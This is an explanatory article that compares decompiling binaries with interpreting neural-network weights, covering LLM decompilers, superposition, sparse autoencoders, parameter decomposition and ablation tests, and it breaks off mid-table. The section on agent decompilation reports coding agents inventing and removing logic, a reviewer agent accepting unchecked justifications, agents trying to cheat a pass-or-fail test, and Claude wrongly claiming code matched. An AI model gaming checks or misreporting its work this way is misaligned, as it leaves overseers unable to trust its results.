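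Decompilers leave `goto` statements, which jump to a labelled line elsewhere in the function, where part of the graph matches no familiar shape. *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C* (Basque, Bajaj and colleagues, 2024) traced them to specific compiler optimisations, including jump threading. Suppose a program tests whether a job is fast, does some work, calls `refresh_jobs()` and then repeats the test. If the first test succeeded, the second is redundant, so the compiler makes a second copy of the `refresh_jobs()` call for that path and jumps from it past the second test. The machine code now has two calls where the programmer wrote one, and a jump that fits no ordinary C construct, so the decompiler writes it as a `goto`.

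The SAILR decompiler looks for traces of such optimisations and reverses them. In the SAILR paper's test on 7,355 functions whose source contained 1,367 gotos, Hex-Rays produced 6,115 gotos and SAILR produced 2,673. An older method called DREAM produced none, but only by repeating conditions and rearranging the code. Turning the graph of its output into that of the source took about twice as many changes as it did for the other two. An analyst who sees many gotos, or the same call twice in quick succession, should first suspect that they came from the optimiser rather than the programmer.

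### The main tools

Decompilers date back to the 1960s, but most modern ones follow a design that Cristina Cifuentes developed in her doctoral thesis, *Reverse Compilation Techniques*. In *A 30-Year Journey from Compilation Student to Decompilation Pioneer*, a 2024 talk for the security conference LABScon, she recalled that she began the work in 1991 after hearing about viruses in DOS programs and submitted the thesis in 1994. Her decompiler, dcc, had one part specific to the processor, one specific to the output language and a general-purpose part between them, so a later designer could in principle replace either of the specific parts without rewriting the general one.

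Hex-Rays began selling a decompiler for its disassembler IDA Pro in 2007. IDA is still a standard commercial tool and has a particularly well-developed system for recognising library functions. The US National Security Agency released Ghidra in 2019. Ghidra is free and open source, and its decompiler supports many kinds of processor, so it is the usual basis for research and automated analysis. Binary Ninja, another commercial product, displays a function at several levels between assembly and C, so an analyst can look for the level where an error first appears. All three let analysts correct names and types and script repetitive work.

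In the tests by Pang and colleagues, the commercial tools were better at recovering instructions, while the open-source ones were better at finding which numbers in a program are addresses of other code or data. Analysts can't decide which tool to trust by price or popularity alone. If they doubt one tool's output, they can open the binary in another.

### What language models add

A traditional decompiler can recover only what its rules can derive from the binary. A language model trained on a great deal of source code can also predict what a programmer would probably have written, including the names. Some systems translate assembly directly into C, but those that rewrite the output of a traditional decompiler have done much better.

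Kohli and colleagues compared eight such systems on 500 C functions compiled for nine types of processor at five optimisation levels, with and without symbols. The best, Agent4Decompile, starts from a traditional decompiler's output and revises it in response to compiler errors and test results. Its code passed the functional tests in 58% of cases, compared with 7% for the best system that worked from assembly. Only 22% of its functions met the much stricter standard of matching decompilation, which requires the code to compile back to the original bytes. Agent4Decompile could probably score higher with a stronger model, because it ran on Gemma 4 31B, which scored far below the leading models on the RPC and Secrets programs.

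Decompiled code can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong, as Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) show in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*. One of their examples, `decode6`, maps a number to a position in a grid whose columns are six units wide, except for a narrower last one. The ten tests supplied with the function never reach the last column. SK2Decompile merged the fixed width of six and the variable width of the last column into one variable. Its version passed all ten tests but gave wrong answers on 30 of 100 new inputs. The unmodified output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays was right on all 100.

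The study looked for such errors systematically by fuzzing, which runs a function on automatically varied inputs and keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code. It ran each original function and its decompiled version on the same inputs and compared the results. It tested two sets of functions, one from ordinary GitHub libraries and one with publicly disclosed security flaws.

| System | Library functions: compiles | Library functions: same behaviour | Vulnerable functions: compiles | Vulnerable functions: same behaviour |
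|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 30% | 27% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 23% | 19% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 64% | 38% |
| DeGPT with a Qwen model, rewriting Ghidra's output | 74% | 69% | 30% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays's output | 80% | 71% | 31% | 25% |
| GLM-5.2, working from assembly | 41% | 28% | 23% | 8% |

The "same behaviour" figures are upper limits, since more inputs could reveal more differences. The two traditional decompilers' failures are still easier to manage. A quarter of Ghidra's library functions did not compile, but nearly all the rest behaved correctly. LLM4Decompile got more functions to compile, but more than a quarter of all its library functions compiled and behaved differently from the original. Analysts see an error when code fails to compile, but get no warning when it compiles with a changed constant.

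The reason seems to be how each system handles missing information. Ghidra labels a four-byte value of unknown type `undefined4`. A language model usually replaces that label with a definite type or field name, which may be invented. Among rewritten library functions that compiled, 53% of those that introduced a new field, type or function name behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the others. Difficult functions may lead to both more invented names and more errors, but the gap remained when Liu and colleagues compared functions of similar length. DeGPT, which lightly edits the existing code and leaves most placeholders alone, had results close to Ghidra's.

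On the vulnerable functions, LLM4Decompile reproduced more behaviour than Ghidra, simply because much more of its output compiled. But in 25 of the 287 cases, its version no longer crashed on the input that exposed the flaw, which happened with none of Ghidra's compiled functions. Someone who searched LLM4Decompile's code for the vulnerability in those cases could conclude that the program was safe.

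These results favour using a model alongside a traditional decompiler and keeping both versions of the code. *Faultless* (2026) automatically checks a model's code against a traditional decompiler's using symbolic execution, which follows a program with algebraic symbols instead of specific input values.

AI agents can also check a decompiler's output by running the program. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tests whether agents can find passwords that a program accepts or write generators for valid serial numbers, and its instructions tell them to treat decompiler output as a hypothesis. With five minutes and three attempts per puzzle, GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 newly generated puzzles but only 3 of 8 existing public ones. This approach has spread quickly. By October 2026, an open-source project connecting coding agents to Ghidra and IDA had over 200,000 GitHub stars, according to InfoQ's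 *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026).

### Why decompilation works

All of these methods depend on knowing exactly what the processor does. Manufacturers publish manuals for their instruction sets, so a disassembler can translate `29 d0` as `sub eax, edx` in every x86-64 program.

Decompilers also depend on compilers producing code in regular patterns. When Basque and colleagues switched off groups of optimisations in the compiler GCC one after another, the number of gotos in Hex-Rays's output for a standard set of Linux tools fell from 3,002 to 602. SAILR reverses GCC's optimisations, but it also worked well on binaries from other compilers, which suggests that those compilers transform code in similar ways. Decompilers do worse when the patterns are unfamiliar. Cifuentes's dcc left a function in assembly if it contained instructions that compilers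 rarely produce, and Kohli and colleagues found that current systems do much worse on programs not originally written in C.

Filling the remaining gaps requires guessing what the programmer intended. A reader who sees a function add up the negative values in a list of records may suspect that the values are debts, because people write programs for recognisable purposes. Language models rely on the same regularity when they suggest names.

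A neural network's architecture is as well specified as an instruction set. But nobody wrote its weights, so researchers can't use a programmer's intentions to infer what the architecture leaves unexplained. Training may produce regular patterns, which researchers have to discover by studying trained networks.

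## Breaking trained weights into readable parts

A researcher can translate a network's weights as exactly as a disassembler translates machine instructions, but will learn very little from it. If entry 4,071 of a neuron's list r is 0.03, the neuron multiplies entry 4,071 of the current vector by 0.03 and adds the result to its sum. Every other entry of r translates the same way, so the full translation is as long as the network and adds nothing to the weights.

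An instruction that fetches four bytes marks them as one value, so the analyst can ask what that value is for. The vectors inside a language model have no such marks. Suppose someone rotates all of these vectors, along with every list of weights that reads from them or writes to them. If r is a list of weights that reads from a vector x, a rotation Q leaves their dot product unchanged, since (Qr) · (Qx) = r · x, and each neuron's activation stays the same. (The steps that rescale the vectors need a small adjustment.) The network behaves exactly as before, although nearly every number in its vectors has changed. So *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models read and edit weights, rotates and reorders the insides of its test networks to prevent an AI agent from succeeding by remembering where something was in an earlier copy.

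Neuron activations can't be freely rotated, because a rotation would change the result of the function f. Neurons therefore form a privileged basis, which led Olah to expect features to line up with them. Many researchers nevertheless stopped using neurons as units of meaning, mainly because of superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Consider a network that has only two activations in which to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

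- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To represent an input, the network multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds the results. To measure a feature, a later neuron takes the product of the activations with that feature's direction. The product of a direction with itself is 1. The product of two different directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. If the true strengths are a, b and c, the neuron that looks for A therefore gets

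a − 0.5 × (b + c)

The second term is the interference, and its effect depends on how many features are present at once. These cases show the effect for features of strength 1. The last column sets negative readings to zero, as the simplest version of f does.

| Features present | Activations | Readings of A, B, C | After f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
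| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered exactly. Two features together each appear at half strength, and three cancel out. This tradeoff is worthwhile if features are rare. If each of the three is independently present in 5% of inputs, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of inputs. The tradeoff improves in a space with thousands of dimensions, because a huge number of directions can be almost at right angles, and the interference between any two of them can be tiny.

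The example also shows why superposition would make neurons hard to read. The first activation is positive for A and negative for both B and C, so a researcher who studied it alone would find a mixture of the three. But a neuron can also respond to several things without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. For example, two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features.

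### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions, researchers can try to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations x and tries to rebuild it as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction on the learned list, and b is a constant vector. The strengths f come from weighted sums of x, with negative results set to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any one input. With activations like those in the example, an autoencoder with three entries could recover A, B and C, because nearly all the points lie along those three lines.

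A transcoder uses a similar learned list to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so researchers can substitute it for the layer and follow the computation from feature to feature. A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

These methods have produced lists of millions of features, many of which match recognisable concepts, but a network performs much worse when their reconstructions replace its own activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that replaced one layer of GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder. The altered model predicted text about as well as GPT-4 would have after 10% of its original training.

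*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the part of x the features fail to rebuild is an error term with no interpretation. It also lists two problems with the features. In feature splitting, a longer list breaks one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features depends partly on the list size the researcher chose. In absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. A feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because the snake feature already covers it. A researcher who relied on the general feature's name would then be wrong about when it activates.

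Bushnaq and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an autoencoder or transcoder is a different model from the network it describes. Its features do not correspond to particular weights in that network. This makes it hard to tell which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or whether the description will still apply to a different kind of text.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this mismatch by dividing the weights instead of the activations. The version that Bushnaq and colleagues developed, called VPD, works on each weight matrix, the grid of weights that turns one vector into another. It writes a matrix W as

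W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ measures how strongly the direction v is present in its input and adds that much of the direction u to its output. The remainder Δ makes the sum exactly equal to the original weights, and training pushes Δ to be small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, and VPD looks for a set in which each input needs very few pieces. A second network estimates each piece's importance g, from 0 to 1, at every token. The method then ablates (removes or weakens) pieces by multiplying each one by a number between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact and one with an importance of 0 may disappear, but the output should hardly change.

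It should also hardly change for any other permitted combination of multipliers. Otherwise, two pieces that cancel each other out could both seem unimportant, since removing both has no effect, even though removing only one would have an effect. There are too many combinations to test them all, so VPD tests some at random and uses gradients to search for the most damaging ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, of which VPD used about 10,000. On average, 205 of them mattered at any one token. Many have a recognisable role. For instance, one pair in the attention layers detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Attention consists of several parallel units called heads. Researchers had often studied these one at a time, but the pieces VPD found usually extend across more than one head. The team also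 used the pieces to rewrite by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model without the remainder Δ. Loss measures the error in predicting text. The last column shows how much of the original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
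| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small set of pieces that is meant to explain each prediction therefore reproduces a noticeably worse model. The 10% figure for GPT-4 came from replacing a single layer, whereas VPD decomposed every layer, but the models differ so much in size that the comparison is loose. The decomposition also breaks down when someone deliberately searches for harmful combinations. A measure of how far the predictions move rose from 0.8 after 20 steps of search to 25 after 160. The team argues that complete resistance to such attacks would not be desirable, but a 30-fold increase leaves a lot of room for improvement.

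VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active parts when each method had its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when the methods had the same objective, although VPD was more robust to testing on an objective it had not been trained on. A few of its pieces also seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input points along v or in the opposite direction. VPD has made progress on connecting explanations to weights, but only in a model thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, and it has not eliminated the mixtures of unrelated jobs that led researchers to look for alternatives to neurons.

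### The dispute over neurons

Both kinds of decomposition would be less necessary if neurons were readable after all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two 2023 results that suggested they were not. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

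In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that neurons were a better basis for explanations than such scores implied. They studied circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One test used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which a model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers ranked the neurons of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this preference, then kept the top neurons and set all the others to their average activation. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, making these circuits as compact as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

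Earlier comparisons often used the output vector of a layer of neurons rather than the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller by switching to the activations. This is what we would expect from the argument about rotation, since there is no reason for individual entries of the output vector to be meaningful. They also estimated each neuron's effect more accurately. But the task, grammatical agreement in sentences built from templates, is narrow, so a small circuit for it does not show that most neurons are understandable.

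Cammarata's October 2026 essay makes that far broader claim. Each neuron has two "poles", one for each sign of its activation. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In the example with three features, the second activation would have two clean poles, positive for B and negative for C, but the first activation's negative pole would still be mixed.

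Cammarata explains much of the remaining mixture as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new meanings from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that it detected two unrelated things. Cammarata also reinterprets a famous example of superposition in an image network, where a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. The superposition account predicts that later neurons read that combination to recover the car, but Cammarata found none that did.

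The 90% figure depends on judgements about how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and whether related phrases in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides measurements that are easier to check. The team, also at Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose neurons are divided into groups called experts. A small component called a router chooses a few experts for each token.

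When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles a passage about, for example, Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, and the descriptions are less precise for weak activations.

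*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published on 23 November, looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix unrelated topics if you look only at its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. An automated description of its inputs did not mention John.

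The paper tests three objections to neurons:

- Neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.
- Meanings may change from layer to layer. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.
- Facts are spread over many neurons. This proved correct, but the neurons involved usually represented concepts related to the fact.

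The 1% result is weaker than it may sound, because the test checks only for unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time. A neuron can contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another without counting as a failure, so an analyst would still need the context to know which meaning applies. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons chosen by their meaning usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It also compares neurons before and after fine-tuning.

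#### A smaller share but a larger number

The Goodfire sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It found how many neurons each model must keep at each token to prevent its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The same pattern appeared in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

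| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The study also qualifies the result for the Goodfire model. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this also applied to the model Goodfire used.

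These numbers are compatible with the earlier ones because Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that determine the choice between two verbs, while inneratom-ai looked for the neurons the model needs to keep all its predictions nearly intact. The reply does not test whether 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study next. Its results matter because even a well-labeled neuron can be one of 286,000 that contribute to a single word. People could not read that many labels, although AI agents might be able to.

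Even if most neurons can be interpreted individually, some superposition remains. GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons all write to vectors with 12,288 entries, so their output directions have to overlap. The recent work suggests that researchers can often read what each neuron contributes, but those contributions still overlap in the combined vector.

The choice of test text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalled that researchers wanted to reverse engineer language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. An average over ordinary text is a poor guide to such behaviour, since weak activations that barely affect the average could matter a lot on a rare input.

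### Can a language model read raw weights?

All the methods so far run the network on text at some stage. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) is a partial exception, using only the weights and a single sample text to identify hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The method works because some attention heads have attention that is spread widely and depends little on content, so a simple weighted summary of the surrounding text approximates their combined output.

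In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a list of 17,253 weights from a small game-playing network, with no tools and no way to run the network. Astra correctly identified the game as Breakout, with a stated confidence of 99%.

The next day, the software engineer Sean Goedecke showed in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that this task was easier than it sounds. Each input to these networks corresponds to a square of the board and a labelled type of object, such as the player or a moving obstacle. Three lines of code turn the first layer into a heatmap of the squares that matter. The heatmap for Breakout shows the player as a row along the bottom, and the one for Pac-Man shows the maze.

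Ahmed (2026) removed most of these clues in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Ahmed trained small image classifiers on five datasets and gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of their roughly 125,000 weights as text, without tools or the names of the datasets and classes. Claude calculated that one network had stopped training after about three updates. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it found that the final layer treats outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are the four vehicle classes, differently from the other six, which are animals.

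To test whether Claude had read the class meanings from the weights, Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the new grouping but still named the outputs in the standard CIFAR-10 order, so its interpretations of nine class pairs were all wrong. It also described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a network for animal photos and labelled the output for trees "frog". Claude reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones.

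Ahmed ran most of the tests only once. Ahmed also notes that following 125,000 weights by hand within one reply may be impossible for any reader, so the study cannot show that Claude would fail with a calculator. In WeightBench's reading tasks, agents could analyse the weights numerically but could not run the network. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 on these tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. When asked to repair a language model, no agent came close to the reference solution.

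#### Networks with an author

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute compared networks written by a language model with trained ones. They asked the model, Astra, to write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, without any training. In one such network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero, and some were as large as 1,000, so its neurons acted as on/off switches. A trained network of the same design used nearly all its weights, and none was larger than 9.

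The team then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, separately, to translate the written network into Python. Both could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. The two models also agreed on how the network works. Two neurons track the direction of the ball, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks.

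Astra did much worse on trained networks for three new games. It recovered where things were on the board but usually missed how the game worked. In one game, a version of Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing to do nothing, but Astra described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Astra had no tools when it read the trained networks, whereas the translators could use Python and, in the main test, the game's source code. But both models also translated the written network correctly when they knew nothing about the game. The written network was easy to decompile, probably mostly because it contained a short plan, as a compiled program does.

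Such plans exist only for some tasks. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same size gives 97%.

### Differences of kind and degree

Only a network's inputs, such as tokens or pixels, and its output scores have anything like the fixed meanings of an instruction set. This helps explain why Claude and Astra did best on the outer layers. In the layers between, researchers have to discover both what the units are and what each one means, and they cannot assume that the answers for one network will apply to another. Networks differ in kind from binaries because nobody designed an instruction set for their concepts. That would still be true if nearly every neuron had one clear job, though the practical work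 would be much easier.

Trained networks also differ in kind from binaries because they have no author, but this is a result of training, not of the weight format itself. Astra's Breakout player is a network with an author, and other models could recover the author's plan. For a trained network, knowing how training works can partly substitute for a plan. Cammarata, for example, explains a strange neuron by the order in which it acquired its meanings.

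Compilers and neural networks both spread computations over many components, but networks do so much more. Compilers do it when they inline functions, for example. In a network, an attention computation can extend across several heads, and a fact can depend on many neurons. The number of neurons involved also depends on what is being explained, from about 200 for a choice between two verbs to hundreds of thousands for everything that contributes to one token.

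Explanations of networks are approximate, and it is less clear whether this makes them different from decompiled code in degree or in kind. The weights are exact, but researchers lose accuracy when they replace them with something shorter, as when VPD's important pieces reproduce only 8–12% of a model's training. Decompilers also make errors, but an analyst can correct them and sometimes recover code that compiles to the original bytes. The Breakout translations show that a network that follows a few rules can have an exact, readable description, so the evidence so far supports a difference of degree. It would be a difference of kind if networks trained for tasks like recognising handwriting had no short exact description. Ordinary software can present the same problem on a small scale. An analyst who decompiles a spam filter may recover the scoring code perfectly and still find no simple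 reason why one word has a weight of 0.31 and another 0.27.

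## Checking that a recovered explanation is correct

Readable code can be wrong, as SK2Decompile's version of `decode6` was, so reverse engineers need ways to test what they have recovered. The simplest is to predict what the program will do and then run it. For example, an analyst who thinks they know how a program checks serial numbers can work out new ones that should be valid and type them in. If the program accepts them, the analyst is probably right about the check, but may still be wrong about the rest of the program.

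Analysts can also run the original code and the reconstruction on the same inputs and compare the outputs, as Liu and colleagues did. This test doesn't need the original compiler, and TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* notes that it works for bank software as well as games. People who rebuild a program without reading its code can use it too. But it covers only the inputs someone tries. If two functions take a 32-bit number and differ on one input, a million random tests will miss the difference 99.98% of the time.

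In matching decompilation, the analyst writes source code, compiles it with the original developers' compiler and settings, and compares the result with the original binary byte by byte. If the two are identical, the recovered code behaves the same as the original on every input.

### A match for one function

Chris Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, gives an example from the racing game *Snowboard Kids 2*. The function has eleven instructions, shown here with shortened names and added notes:

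```
   addiu $sp, $sp, -0x18   ; make room in memory
   sw    $ra, 0x10($sp)    ; save the return address
   lh    $a0, 0x0($a0)     ; fetch a two-byte number
   slti  $v0, $a0, 0x4     ; is it less than 4?
   bnel  $v0, $zero, L     ; if so, go to L, but first
   addiu $a0, $zero, 0x4   ;   replace the number with 4
L: jal   func_80057564     ; call another function with it
   nop                     ; do nothing
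   lw    $ra, 0x10($sp)    ; recover the return address
   jr    $ra               ; return, but first
   addiu $sp, $sp, 0x18    ;   give back the memory
```

The "but first" notes reflect a quirk of this processor, which runs the instruction after a jump before the jump takes effect. Lewis's C version is equivalent to this:

```c
void func_800B0858(short *p) {
    if (*p < 4)
        func_80057564(4);
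    else
        func_80057564(*p);
}
```

The C code contains two calls and the machine code only one, because the compiler merged them. To get a match, the analyst has to find source code that compiles to the same instructions in the same order, using the same registers. Lewis had to infer the compiler from patterns in the instructions, and thinks it was probably GCC 2.7.2.

If the bytes are identical, the processor will perform the same steps whatever number the function receives, so nobody has to test any inputs. This holds only if `func_80057564` and the data in memory are also the same, so the guarantee covers the whole game only once everything matches. It also applies only to the game as built with the old compiler. Source code that relies on that compiler's quirks, like the function that reads a variable before it is set, could behave differently with a new one.

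An analyst can't learn from a match why the number has to be at least 4. The bytes would also be the same whether the analyst named the function `set_volume` or `choose_snowboard`. Lewis points out that someone could even paste the original assembly into a C file and count it as a match. He therefore wants a good match to resemble code that a programmer of the period might have written, and he checks how the rest of the game uses a function before naming it.

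### What agents did with a pass-or-fail test

At first, Lewis chose each function himself and used AI agents when he got stuck. He thought fully automatic matching was a long way off. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes his later approach, in which a script estimated which remaining function was easiest, mostly from its length and number of jumps, and passed it to Claude. Claude wrote C code, compiled it, compared the bytes with the original and tried again, with instructions to give up if ten attempts made no progress. The loop could run unattended for more than eight hours.

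Lewis made more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months. A chart described by Simon Willison shows the matched share of the game's code rising from 20% to 25% between early September and mid-November 2025, then to 45% by 2 December. Lewis expected that Claude Opus 4.5 could eventually match about 79% of the functions. But much of the code it wrote used raw address arithmetic and `goto` statements, and he thought ugly matches were hardly more useful than assembly to someone trying to understand the game.

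GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* measured success on 60 functions from two other games, chosen to range from easy to hard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined with conventional tools matched 74% of them on average, with a limit of 12 attempts per function. Twelve functions did not match in any run. Claude could see the assembly its code produced but had no tool for comparing it with the original before submitting, and it often wrongly concluded that the two were identical.

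Without an automatic check, errors in decompiled code can go unnoticed, as Maurice Heumann found when he used agents to rebuild a first-person shooter in C++ (*500+ Billion Tokens Later*, 2026). Three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. After a month they had decompiled about 80% of the game, which could start, show its menu and load maps. Heumann took this as a sign that the code was good, but although it was very readable, much of it was wrong. The agents had used incorrect data layouts, invented some logic and removed other logic as unnecessary.

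The reviewing agent could consult the original game, but Heumann had never defined what counted as correct. He had also asked for modernised code, so some differences were intentional. When a worker's comment gave a reason for a difference, the reviewer tended to accept it without checking the original.

Heumann then introduced an automatic test that gave the agents a pass or fail result for each function. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as the 2009 *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that the agents first tried to cheat the test. After three months and an estimated 600–700 billion tokens, the reconstruction contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The other 16% may also be correct, but they have no byte-for-byte match to guarantee it.

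Matching a game's code has become so easy that decomp.dev, a site where volunteers tracked their progress, announced in October 2026 that it was closing. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the site's administrator said a moderately sized game used to take several people years, and that new models such as GPT-6 Astra had greatly sped up the work. The administrator also complained that some people now used agents only to push up the percentage of matched code. TechSpot adds that many recent successes built on five or six years of work by volunteers, so agents do not deserve all the credit.

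### Testing explanations of networks

No compiler can turn an explanation of a trained network back into its exact weights, so interpretability has no equivalent of a byte match. Researchers instead change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

Ablation is the most common method. It means replacing a component's signal with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt, which is known as resampling. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain circuit makes a language model choose "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". The circuit is necessary if ablating it damages this ability, and sufficient if the ability survives when the researcher ablates everything else.

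Causal scrubbing tests a claim about what a component's signal means. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the method as replacing activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If a component represents only whether the subject is plural, its activation on "The pilots near the car" should work just as well in the sentence about secretaries. A vague explanation can pass this test too easily. Someone who claims that every detail of the input matters can swap in only identical inputs, so nothing will change.

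A researcher can also replace a component with its explanation, as Tigges and colleagues did with neurons and their written descriptions. This shows how much of the component's effect the explanation captures, but only on average over the test data.

Two scores summarise how well a circuit explains a behaviour. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the model's output when the researcher replaces the signals outside it. One version is

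F = −average of D(model's probabilities, circuit's probabilities)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, so the best possible score is zero. Completeness measures whether the circuit includes everything that contributes to the behaviour. If the model can still do the task after the researcher ablates the circuit, the circuit is missing something.

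#### Backup paths and altered inputs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of how a faithful circuit can be incomplete. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either copy is 1. The table shows the output for an input of 1, where "kept" means the researcher sets every other component to zero.

| Version | No further change | Force A to 0 | Force B to 0 |
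|---|---|---|---|
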